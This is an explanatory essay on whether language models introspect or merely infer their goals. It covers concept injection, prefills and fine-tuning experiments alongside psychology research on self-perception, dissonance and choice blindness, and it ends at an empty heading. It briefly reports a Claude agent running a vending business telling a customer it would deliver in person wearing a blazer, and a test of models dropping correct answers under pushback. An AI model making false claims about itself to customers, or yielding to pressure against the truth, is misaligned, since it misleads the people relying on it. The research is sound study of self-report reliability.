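# Do language models infer their own goals from their behavior or introspect them?

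## What is the difference between inferring a goal and introspecting it?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, readily give fluent answers to questions about themselves, such as what they value, which of two tasks they would rather do or how they would behave under pressure. These answers are self-reports, which are statements a person or a model makes about its own preferences, goals, reasons, states or likely behavior.

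Self-inference means working out one's own preferences or reasons from one's visible behavior, as an observer would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of a person who learns that they are angry by seeing their own face in a mirror. The person is right, but anyone else looking at the face could have reached the same conclusion. An accurate self-report counts as introspection only if the state it describes caused it. Psychologists have argued for half a century about which of the two people do. The question is newer for language models, and in one way easier, because researchers can read and alter the numbers inside a model while it runs.

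### How a language model comes to talk about itself

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It writes by adding one token, processing the lengthened text, and then adding another. Its weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These temporary numbers, called activations, are the model's internal activity. The context window is the text the model can read while answering, including its own earlier turns. A new conversation starts with an empty window, so the model can't see what it chose in earlier conversations unless a person or a memory feature adds a record of it.

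Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how a model acquires its assistant character. In pre-training, the network learns to continue books, news articles, code and forum threads, which it cannot do well without modeling the people and characters in them. In post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the network's weights so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. Adjusting a trained model's weights on chosen examples is called fine-tuning, and experimenters also use it to give a model a tendency they have designed. On this view, the Assistant is roughly a character that the network simulates, built out of personas from pre-training, though Marks and his co-authors are unsure how complete the account is. It would explain some odd self-reports. One Claude model that was running a vending-machine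 business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It probably based that claim on a general notion of how a salesperson looks.

A model reads its own earlier turns as text, so a researcher can insert text into those turns as if the model had written it. This text is called a prefill, and experimenters use it to attribute to the model a choice it never made.

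### What counts as a preference

"Goal" and "preference" here mean a stable tendency to choose some outcomes over others. Neither word implies feeling. The tendency shows up in choices, so a researcher can measure it without asking the model anything about itself. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this with invented characters who shop for things like washing machines. Each character has five hidden numbers, p₁ to p₅, for how much noise, price and so on matter to it. The value of a machine x to that character is

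U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The formula puts each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its importance and adds up the results. The researchers fine-tuned a model on choices that follow this formula. They then offered it pairs of machines and used logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to either-or outcomes, to recover the five numbers that its choices implied. They also asked the model to state the numbers. If the stated numbers match the recovered ones, the report is accurate. A match doesn't show whether the report is also grounded, meaning that it comes from the same internal process as the behavior it describes.

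### Four routes to one sentence

Suppose a researcher offers a model a hundred choices between a sure payment and a gamble worth the same on average, and the model takes the sure payment eighty times. The researcher then asks the model whether it takes risks, and it replies, "No, I'm fairly cautious." The model could have arrived at this correct answer in at least four ways.

The model's reply could be a direct readout of its present state. In that case, the question triggers some of the same internal activity that inclines the model toward the sure payment, and the reply depends on that activity.

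The model could also be drawing on stored self-knowledge, a fact about itself that it recalls from its weights without checking its present state. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. A model that says "I'm fairly cautious" might be doing the same.

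If the hundred choices are still in the context window, self-inference is enough for the model to describe its goal. It can read that it chose the sure payment eighty times and summarize that pattern as any other reader would.

The remaining possibility is generic self-description, in which a model's self-report comes from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. For example, a model might describe itself as careful because assistants usually are. Such a report would fit other models equally well, and it is accurate only if the model is typical.

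### Telling the routes apart

The wording of the reply does not show whether the model inferred its goal or introspected it, so experimenters have to change something and see whether the reply changes too. They mainly use four changes. Inference and introspection predict the following results for the cautious model.

| Route | Hide the record of choices | Give the same record to another model | Ask about AI assistants in general | Train the model to gamble, ask again with no record |
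| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct readout | Still accurate | Other model does worse | Answers differ if the model is unusual | Reply changes |
| Stored self-knowledge | Still accurate | Other model does worse | Answers differ if the model is unusual | Reply changes only if training also altered the stored fact |
| Self-inference | Accuracy goes | Other model does as well | Answers differ if the record is unusual | No basis for a reply |
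| Generic self-description | Same reply | Same reply from the other model | Same answer | Same reply, now wrong |

A researcher can easily hide the record of a model's choices by asking about them in a separate context window, as Atkinson and colleagues did. When the record has to stay in view, a researcher can give it to another model too. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this across a set of behavioral tests in *Strangers to Themselves*. An outside model that read a given model's history predicted that model's behavior better than the model itself did from the same history (average correlations of 0.28 and 0.19), so the useful information was in the record.

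To control for generic self-description, Blandfort and Pawar asked a model about itself and then asked the same question about another subject. In one test, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and then how often a capable AI assistant would. It answered 0% to both. This comparison is less informative when all models behave alike, so they also estimated how much of a model's behavior was particular to it. They correlated the model's measured rates with the average of the other models (r), calculated the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow (c), and took 1 − (r/c)² as the share of behavior particular to that model. The share was about 0.04 for which academic subjects a model finds hard, and about 0.97 for some tests of whether a model working as an agent keeps to a policy.

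That is one reason to fine-tune the model to take gambles and ask again. If it still calls itself cautious, the answer was generic or came from an outdated stored fact. If the answer changes, the model may have read out its new tendency, or it may be repeating a new stored fact. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that fine-tuning on gambles may create the tendency and separately store the fact "I am risk-seeking". The model's report would then be accurate, and would have changed when the tendency did, without depending on the tendency. So retraining alone may never distinguish direct readout from stored self-knowledge.

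A more precise tool is concept injection, which adds a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity while it runs. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) describes the method, which follows Lindsey's. The researcher records the model's activations on a prompt about the concept and subtracts its activations on a neutral prompt to get a vector v. Then, at a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activity h with h + α·v, where α sets the strength. The weights do not change, so the injection cannot add new facts to them. If the researcher injects the pattern for text in capitals and asks whether the model detects an injected thought, there is no obvious reason for the pattern to make the model answer "yes, I detect one" unless it detects its altered state. But a commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the injection might instead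 incline the model to bring up the concept, and that "yes" is a natural way to start doing so.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Privileged access is information about oneself that an outsider with the same visible evidence does not have. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. To motivate this condition, they describe an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person then correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report through the reading, but few people would call that introspection.

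Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation about the model's own state, not merely from the state itself. Everything a model outputs comes from its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive derives the label from its activations, but nobody calls this introspection on its sentiment representations. They compare this to programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

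Singh and colleagues' clearest example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. The rule could reliably detect tampering using internal evidence, but it would monitor itself no more than a thermostat does. Before crediting a model with more than this, they would want the internal signal to respond to various kinds of abnormality and to influence other processes, such as hedging an answer. They would also want the signal to vary independently of its cue, for instance by staying off when the state is large but nobody has tampered with it.

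Lindsey's definition includes a similar requirement among its four criteria. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The influence must be internal, so the model can't work out its state by reading what it has already written. And the report must rest on a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model registers the state internally before or while putting it into words. Lindsey gives the example of a researcher who stimulates a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" simply because "love" was the most likely word to finish the sentence. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this last criterion.

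*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a less strict condition. Anomaly detection can be the first stage of a second-order computation, and only a direct jump from disturbance to report fails the test. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no criterion for testing their own condition directly. For someone deciding whether to believe a model about its goals, even a simple detector would be very useful if it were reliable. But a detector that relies on a cue fails when the cue no longer indicates what it stands for, and its past success would give no warning of this.

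### Philosophical accounts of self-knowledge

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds, and the disagreement affects what it is fair to ask of a model. According to inner-sense accounts, people detect their own mental states through something like perception. David Armstrong called it a "self-scanning process in the brain". Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a mechanism that copies a desire, adds "I desire that" to the front and stores the result as a belief. The machine counterpart is direct readout, a strong kind of introspection that Singh and colleagues find unproven in models.

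Peter Carruthers denies that people introspect their beliefs, desires and decisions. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers 2011) argues that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others, and that their only advantage in their own case is extra evidence such as inner speech and mental imagery. Daryl Bem's earlier self-perception theory similarly held that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behavior and its circumstances. Carruthers's main evidence is that people confabulate, giving sincere-sounding explanations that do not describe the real cause, even about ordinary thoughts they had moments ago. He argues that anyone who thinks people sometimes introspect and sometimes interpret must explain when they do each, and that nobody has done so in a way that fits the data. A reply published beneath the essay objects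 that a person would seem to need some other access to a belief to learn that saying something in inner speech goes with believing it. The reply adds that errors about one's own mind do not show that one is as error-prone there as about other minds. If Carruthers is right, though, a model that only infers its goals learns about them in the same way people learn about theirs.

On "transparent" accounts, people asked whether they believe a war is coming answer by considering the state of the world rather than their own minds. Alex Byrne turns this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. He extends the approach to intentions in Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*. A model could do something comparable by working through a gamble and reporting its choice. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation and note that it meets the demand for privileged access without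 requiring anything second-order. The report could well be grounded, since the same process produces both the choice and the report. But Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering a question can create a belief that wasn't there before. A model that weighs a gamble afresh might likewise form a preference on the spot, which is a reason to measure how it tends to choose separately from asking it about its preference.

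The "lightweight" account has the weakest requirements. Kammerer and Frankish count a system as introspecting if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behavior. Comsa and Shanahan require only an accurate report that is causally linked to the state. In their test case, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature, the setting for how randomly it picks tokens, was high or low. Song and colleagues gave four newer models varied versions of the request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, and they judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models' temperatures.

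In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova rejects the lightweight account for three reasons. A model has no lasting subject for the self-knowledge to belong to. It judges from public text, so it could mistake another system's states for its own. And many systems that nobody thinks introspect can regulate themselves. Whether a model has a lasting subject affects what we should call its self-reports, but doesn't settle whether they are accurate. An experimenter can test the concern about public text by giving the same text to another model and seeing whether it identifies the first model's states just as well.

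## Do people work out what they like from what they have chosen?

In papers of 1967 and 1972, Daryl Bem set out self-perception theory, the idea that people can infer their attitudes, emotions and other internal states from their own behavior. In his best-known example, a person who is asked whether they like brown bread answers that they must, because they are always eating it. Bem and McConnell (1970, quoted in Greenwald 1975) restricted the theory to cases where internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". To that extent, a person has to rely on the same evidence as an outside observer.

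The circumstances matter as much as the behavior. If the local shop sells only brown bread, an observer can learn very little about what a person likes from seeing them eat it. The same is true of anything people do under orders or for a large reward. Bem used this point to reinterpret a set of experiments that other psychologists had explained in terms of discomfort.

### The boring task

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting thoughts and try to relieve the discomfort, often by changing one of them. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, then half an hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. In two of the three groups, the experimenter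 then said that an assistant had failed to turn up, and offered the student money to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. One group was offered $1 and the other $20. The next participant was actually an undergraduate hired for the role. The control group skipped this step. Finally, an interviewer who seemed to be working on a separate study, and who did not know the student's group, asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been from −5 to +5.

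The control group's average rating was −0.45. Students who received $20 gave −0.05, about the same, and students who received $1 gave +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by proposing that total dissonance depends on the ratio D / (D + C), where D is everything that clashes with the thought "I said it was fun" and C is everything that fits with it. A payment of $20 is a good reason for having said it, so it adds a lot to C and lowers the ratio. If D is 4, raising C from 1 to 12 cuts the ratio from 0.8 to 0.25. A student who lied for $1 has a high ratio and can't take back what he said, so the easiest way to lower it is to decide that the pegs were fairly interesting.

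They also considered whether the $1 students had simply made a better speech and so persuaded themselves. Two raters who didn't know the payments scored recordings of the conversations, and the $20 students scored slightly higher on all five ratings. Another problem is harder to dismiss. The analysis left out 11 students who were suspicious, refused the job, told the other participant the truth or wanted to explain things to her afterwards. These were seven of the 27 students in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group. If the students who hated the tasks most were also the most likely to refuse or tell the truth, leaving them out would have raised the $1 average without anyone changing their mind.

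Bem thought that no discomfort was needed to explain the result. He played observers a recording of a man enthusiastically describing the peg-turning task, a method he called interpersonal simulation. He told some of them that the man had been paid $1 and others that he had been paid $20, then asked how much the man had really enjoyed the task. The observers who were told $1 thought he had enjoyed it more, which matches the students' own ratings in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. A person might praise a dull task for $20 without meaning it, so the praise is poor evidence of what he thinks, but someone who says the same thing for $1 probably means it. Bem proposed that the students had reasoned about themselves in the same way.

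The simulation shows that a short description contains enough information to produce the pattern, but not that the students used that information. Someone who predicts a friend's headache by counting the friend's drinks has not shown that the friend learns of the headache the same way. Bem's observers may have predicted the effects of dissonance, without experiencing them, from an everyday understanding of how people talk themselves into things. The students also had evidence that the observers lacked, since they had just spent an hour on the tasks and could presumably remember being bored. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison between a language model and an outside model has the same limit.

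Psychologists looked for a case in which the two theories would make opposite predictions. One proposed test was to remind people of their original opinion before measuring how much it had changed. According to dissonance theory, the reminder should produce more change by sharpening the conflict between opinion and behavior, whereas self-perception theory implies less change because the reminder strengthens the internal cue. Greenwald argued that such tests could not decide between the theories, because neither is precise enough to make a prediction that the other contradicts. In this test, the reminder may also make a firm opinion harder to abandon, so a dissonance theorist could accept either result.

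### Blaming the pill

The clearest difference between the theories is that dissonance is supposed to be unpleasant, while self-inference need not feel like anything. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper used this difference in *Dissonance and the pill* (1974). They gave 77 male college freshmen a placebo pill, supposedly as part of a separate experiment. They told some that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no side effects. Each student then wrote an essay arguing against his own opinion, a procedure called induced compliance. In most later versions, the experimenter varies how free people feel to refuse instead of how much they are paid.

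Among students who expected no side effects, those who felt free to refuse moved toward the position in their essay more than those who had little choice. Among those who felt free to refuse, students who expected the pill to make them tense did not move, and students who expected it to relax them moved further than those who expected no side effects. The psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel explain that students who could blame the pill for their tension felt less dissonance, and so had less reason to change their attitudes. Bem's theory has trouble explaining this result, because the essay and the freedom to refuse were the same whatever a student was told about the pill, so his behavior gave him the same evidence about his opinion.

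But the experiment also depends on students being wrong about why they felt tense. Croyle and Cooper (1983) place it within Schachter and Singer's two-factor theory of emotion, in which people notice that they are aroused and then use their situation to work out what they are feeling. If the students did this, they inferred the cause of their tension from what they were told about a pill. That is still self-inference, even though they didn't infer their opinion from their behavior.

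Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) then argued that each theory explains different cases. They distinguished positions that a person finds acceptable, even if not ideal, from positions the person rejects. Someone who wants a small tax cut might accept a larger one but reject a tax rise. The results favored dissonance theory when people argued for a position they rejected, and self-perception theory when they argued for one they found acceptable. This fits Bem's condition quite well, because people who find several positions acceptable have only weak internal cues about which they prefer, so an essay they have just written can influence their judgment.

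Many psychologists came to accept this division, in which dissonance applies to clear and important attitudes and self-perception applies to vague ones. The experiments behind it were very small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists an average of 10 people per condition for the pill study and 8 for the 1977 study.

### Does it matter whether people felt free?

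Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the essay experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They registered the design and the main analyses before collecting data. Their model was an experiment by Croyle and Cooper with 10 students per group, which had found an enormous effect, with a Cohen's d of 2.40. (Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups, and 0.2 is usually considered small.)

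In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a rise in the students' own tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the rise after the experimenter reminded them that the choice to do so was completely theirs. Another group was told to write arguments for it. A third group was free to refuse and wrote about other policies a university committee might look into, so nothing they wrote clashed with their opinion of the fees. Most students had also given their opinion of the rise a week or more earlier.

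| Average score | For the policy, free to refuse | For the policy, on instruction | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
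| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions. The effect of choice on support for the policy was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so even a small effect in the predicted direction is unlikely. Students who argued for higher fees opposed them less than students who wrote a neutral essay (d = 0.26), but were still firmly against them on average.

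This is a problem for both theories. Dissonance theorists had long held that people need to feel responsible for what they wrote, since otherwise they can blame the instruction. Bem's theory also requires choice, because an observer would learn little about a student's opinion from an essay the student had to write.

Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort scores count against self-perception as an explanation of the remaining effect, because self-perception involves no discomfort. That argument is weaker than it looks, because among students who freely argued for the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favorable to it, and the researchers found no sign that discomfort caused the change in opinion. The students may well have felt bad while something else changed their minds. It could be self-persuasion, in which spending a few minutes thinking up reasons for a fee rise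 makes the rise seem slightly more reasonable. Festinger and Carlsmith thought their recordings had ruled this out for the boring task. Self-persuasion would explain why writing the essay affected opinions and having a choice didn't, though the replication was not designed to test it.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2024) object that the instructed students rated their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies reported even higher perceived choice in their low-choice groups, and that researchers interpreted all nine as supporting the theory. Another group of critics, Pauer and colleagues, reanalyzed the data and found that among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed more. But students weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less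 free, and a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel pushed into writing the essay and be hard to persuade.

Sleegers and colleagues also reviewed 104 earlier experiments that used the essay method. The median was 13.5 people per condition, and none of the experimenters had registered their plans in advance. An experimenter needs about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology (d = 0.43), and none of the 104 experiments had that many. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one method. The case against the pill experiment may be stronger. That experiment used groups of about 10 to measure how a pill story altered the effect of choice, but the effect of choice itself did not appear with more than 1,300 students in each group. Researchers have since run the essay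 task on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, where choice can be varied in the same way.

### Liking what one has chosen

The free-choice method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, is closer to everyday life than induced compliance, which gets people to act against their opinions. It also bears more directly on whether people learn their tastes from their choices. As Sharot and colleagues (2010) describe it, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Many experimenters have found that the chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall, which psychologists call spreading. According to dissonance theory, people play down the chosen item's faults and the rejected item's merits because these are uncomfortable to think about. According to self-perception theory, people infer from having picked an item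 that they must like it more.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading can appear even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose a person's true liking for two posters is 5.4 and 4.6. The person rates them in a hurry and gives both a 5. They then choose the first poster because they like it more. When asked to rate the posters again, they take more care and answer 5.4 and 4.6. The ratings of the chosen and rejected posters now differ by 0.8, and an experimenter using Brehm's method would conclude that choosing caused the difference.

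Suppose people first rate item A higher than item B by Δ. Chen and Risen assume that if liking is stable, the average gap across everyone will still be Δ at the second rating. People who choose A tend to like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B do. On average, the later gap is therefore larger than Δ among those who chose A and smaller than Δ among those who chose B. The experimenter scores spreading as movement toward whichever item each person chose, so both groups get positive scores on average. For example, suppose Δ is 1, and the 75% of people who choose A later show an average gap of 1.4. The other 25% must then average −0.2 to keep the overall average at 1. The groups' spreading scores are 0.4 and 1.2, which average 0.6 across everyone, even though no one's preferences have changed.

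The same mistake can occur without any ratings. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) gave four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys a choice between two items that they seemed to like equally, and then a choice between the rejected item and a third one. The children took the rejected item only 37% of the time. This would suggest that rejecting it had made them like it less if the expected rate were 50%, but Chen and Risen replied that 50% is the wrong baseline. Three items, A, B and C, can be ranked in six ways, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of the three rankings that put A above B, namely ABC, ACB or CAB. C ranks above B in two of these, so a child whose tastes never change should take B about a third of the time.

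To find out how much this matters, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints, and later to rank them again. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among students who hadn't chosen yet, the prints they would later choose and reject moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, so choosing didn't cause roughly four fifths of the apparent effect. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet Chen and Risen got a statistically significant result when they analyzed the same data in one of the usual ways, which drops people who chose their lower-ranked print and compares the rest with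 the whole control group.

They then repeated the experiment with 100 students, this time guaranteeing each student the print they chose. Spreading was 1.94 places for students who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who hadn't, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). So about half of the spreading appeared before the choice, and choosing may have caused the other half.

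Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is false as stated, although part of it can be recovered. The error has limited importance because the spreading observed in students who had not yet chosen does not depend on the theorem. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also point to experiments in which the artefact should not arise, such as those using blind choice.

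In a blind-choice experiment, people choose without seeing the options, so the choice can't reveal what they already liked. Sharot and colleagues had people choose between holiday destinations that they believed were flashing up too briefly to read, then told them which one they had picked. Ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose afterwards, but not when a computer openly made the choice. Johansson and colleagues (2013) also found that choices can affect later preferences. They used choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the choice they are explaining is not the one they made. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled free-choice experiments designed to rule out the possibility that choices only reveal existing preferences, and concluded that choosing still had a real effect.

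### What stands today

Choosing something seems to make people like it more, but by less than the older free-choice experiments suggested. Arguing for something also makes people slightly more favorable to it, whether or not they felt free to refuse. Neither finding establishes that people infer their attitudes from their behavior. Even the blind-choice result has two possible explanations. People who are told they picked Greece, and who believe they saw the options unconsciously, might conclude that they must have wanted to go there. They might equally start thinking about its beaches because they want to be happy with their choice.

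The more direct tests of Bem's idea change which past behavior people have in mind, rather than the behavior itself. Chaiken and Baldwin (1981) sorted people by whether their views on the environment were well or poorly defined, then gave them questionnaires worded to remind them of either environmentally friendly or unfriendly things they had done. People with poorly defined views described themselves as more environmentalist after recalling friendly actions and less so after recalling unfriendly ones, while people with well-defined views hardly changed. Bem's condition predicts this result, which is some of the best support for the theory in its original, limited form.

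Critcher and Gilovich (2010) found that people also infer their attitudes from evidence that no observer could have. In four studies, people used their own daydreaming to judge how much they were enjoying a task. If their minds had wandered to pleasant things, or to many different things, they tended to conclude that they were bored, unless the experimenters drew their attention to another explanation for the wandering. This is much as Carruthers would expect, and it means that a person can predict their own attitudes better than an outside observer can without introspecting them.

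## Do people know why they chose what they chose?

People who judge their enjoyment of a task by noticing their own daydreaming are using evidence that nobody else has. Explaining a choice is harder, because they have to identify what caused it. Someone who says "I took this pair of stockings because it's sheerer" is claiming that the sheerness affected their choice, and an experimenter can test that claim by offering several pairs that are all equally sheer.

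### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. The researchers guessed that people were shopping around out of habit, and so held off on whatever they saw first. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Unlike knit, weave or sheerness, a pair's position on a table doesn't make sense as a reason for liking it.

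In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide. People also made the opposite mistake. A power saw running outside the room had no detectable effect on how students rated a film, yet 55% of those who heard it said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

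Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by using theories they share with everyone around them to judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, an outsider with the same theories should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her in four ways. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw a file guessed how much such details would influence their own ratings.

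| Rating of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and the true effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades should count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed crediting people with awareness of an influence only when their reports are more accurate than an observer's. This standard requires privileged access. The experiment is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because each correlation compares averages for only five details, and averaging over many readers hides anything an individual might have known about her own unusual reactions.

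### Thoughts and the processes behind them

Nisbett and Wilson's claim is narrower than its reputation, because they denied only that people have direct access to the processes that produce a judgment or a choice. They accepted that people have access to mental contents, so a person knows what they are attending to and what they currently feel, and knows more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people solved a puzzle by tying a weight to a hanging cord and swinging it, usually within 45 seconds of Maier casually setting a cord in motion. One of them, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the professor had this image but doubted that it was the process that solved the problem.

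The distinction matters for goals, since someone can know perfectly well that they want to leave their job and be wrong about why.

The stockings study is also open to an objection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and introspection with reasoning or looking back. Suppose a shopper looks along the table, thinks the last pair seems a little finer, and takes it for that reason. "It seemed finer" is then a true report of the thought that led to the choice. The pair isn't finer, and the shopper doesn't know that its position prompted the thought, but nobody would expect introspection to reveal either fact. This seems a fair correction to the broadest readings of the study, but it doesn't change the practical finding that people don't know some of what influences them and will confidently deny it.

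Nisbett and Wilson raised several problems with their own studies. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who named another cause could have been right. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

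Another difficulty is that a position effect is a fact about a group. Some of the people who took the rightmost pair would have taken it wherever it lay, and no one can tell which ones. To show that a particular person's explanation is false, a researcher has to know what caused that person's choice.

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain, which leaves the halves largely unable to share information. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one of these split-brain patients by showing a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. He then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere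 had never seen the snow. Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to a left-hemisphere circuit he called "the interpreter", and *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich et al., 2017) applies the idea to everyone. The case shows how readily people make up an explanation when they lack the relevant information. But this patient lacked it because of surgery, so his case can't show how often people with intact brains do.

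### The wrong photograph

In choice blindness experiments, people with intact brains can be wrong about their own choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Some participants had two seconds to look, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter hid a copy of the other photograph behind each one. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid over the hidden card, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected. The experimenter then asked why they had chosen it.

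Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. After the session, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, finally described the trick, and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the switched photographs. Including these identifications and doubtful cases, the total was at most 26% of swaps. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

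The researchers also compared explanations for switched photographs with explanations for photographs people had chosen. Raters who did not know which was which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The explanations were about the same length, and people were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say. The one difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but they did so in only 5% of those explanations.

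Most explanations, such as "she has a nice face", would have suited either woman, but a few fitted only one. Some people praised a feature that only the substituted woman had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so they were clearly confabulating. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, saying they liked the woman's smile while holding a picture of someone solemn.

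Johansson and colleagues' data don't establish that people also confabulate most of their ordinary explanations, a radical reading the researchers consider. If true and false explanations sound alike, we can't infer from this how common each kind is. Someone who explains a choice by looking at the photograph in their hand and naming what they like about it will often name what originally attracted them, provided nobody has switched the photograph. This is self-inference, and it probably works quite well in ordinary life.

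People who missed a swap may still have had access to their reasons while choosing. They may have taken in too little of the faces to notice the switch, or forgotten their choice during the two seconds the swap took, or the new picture may have overwritten their memory. The experiment shows that whatever memory they kept of choosing was usually too weak to stop them from explaining a choice they hadn't made.

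### Opinions turned around

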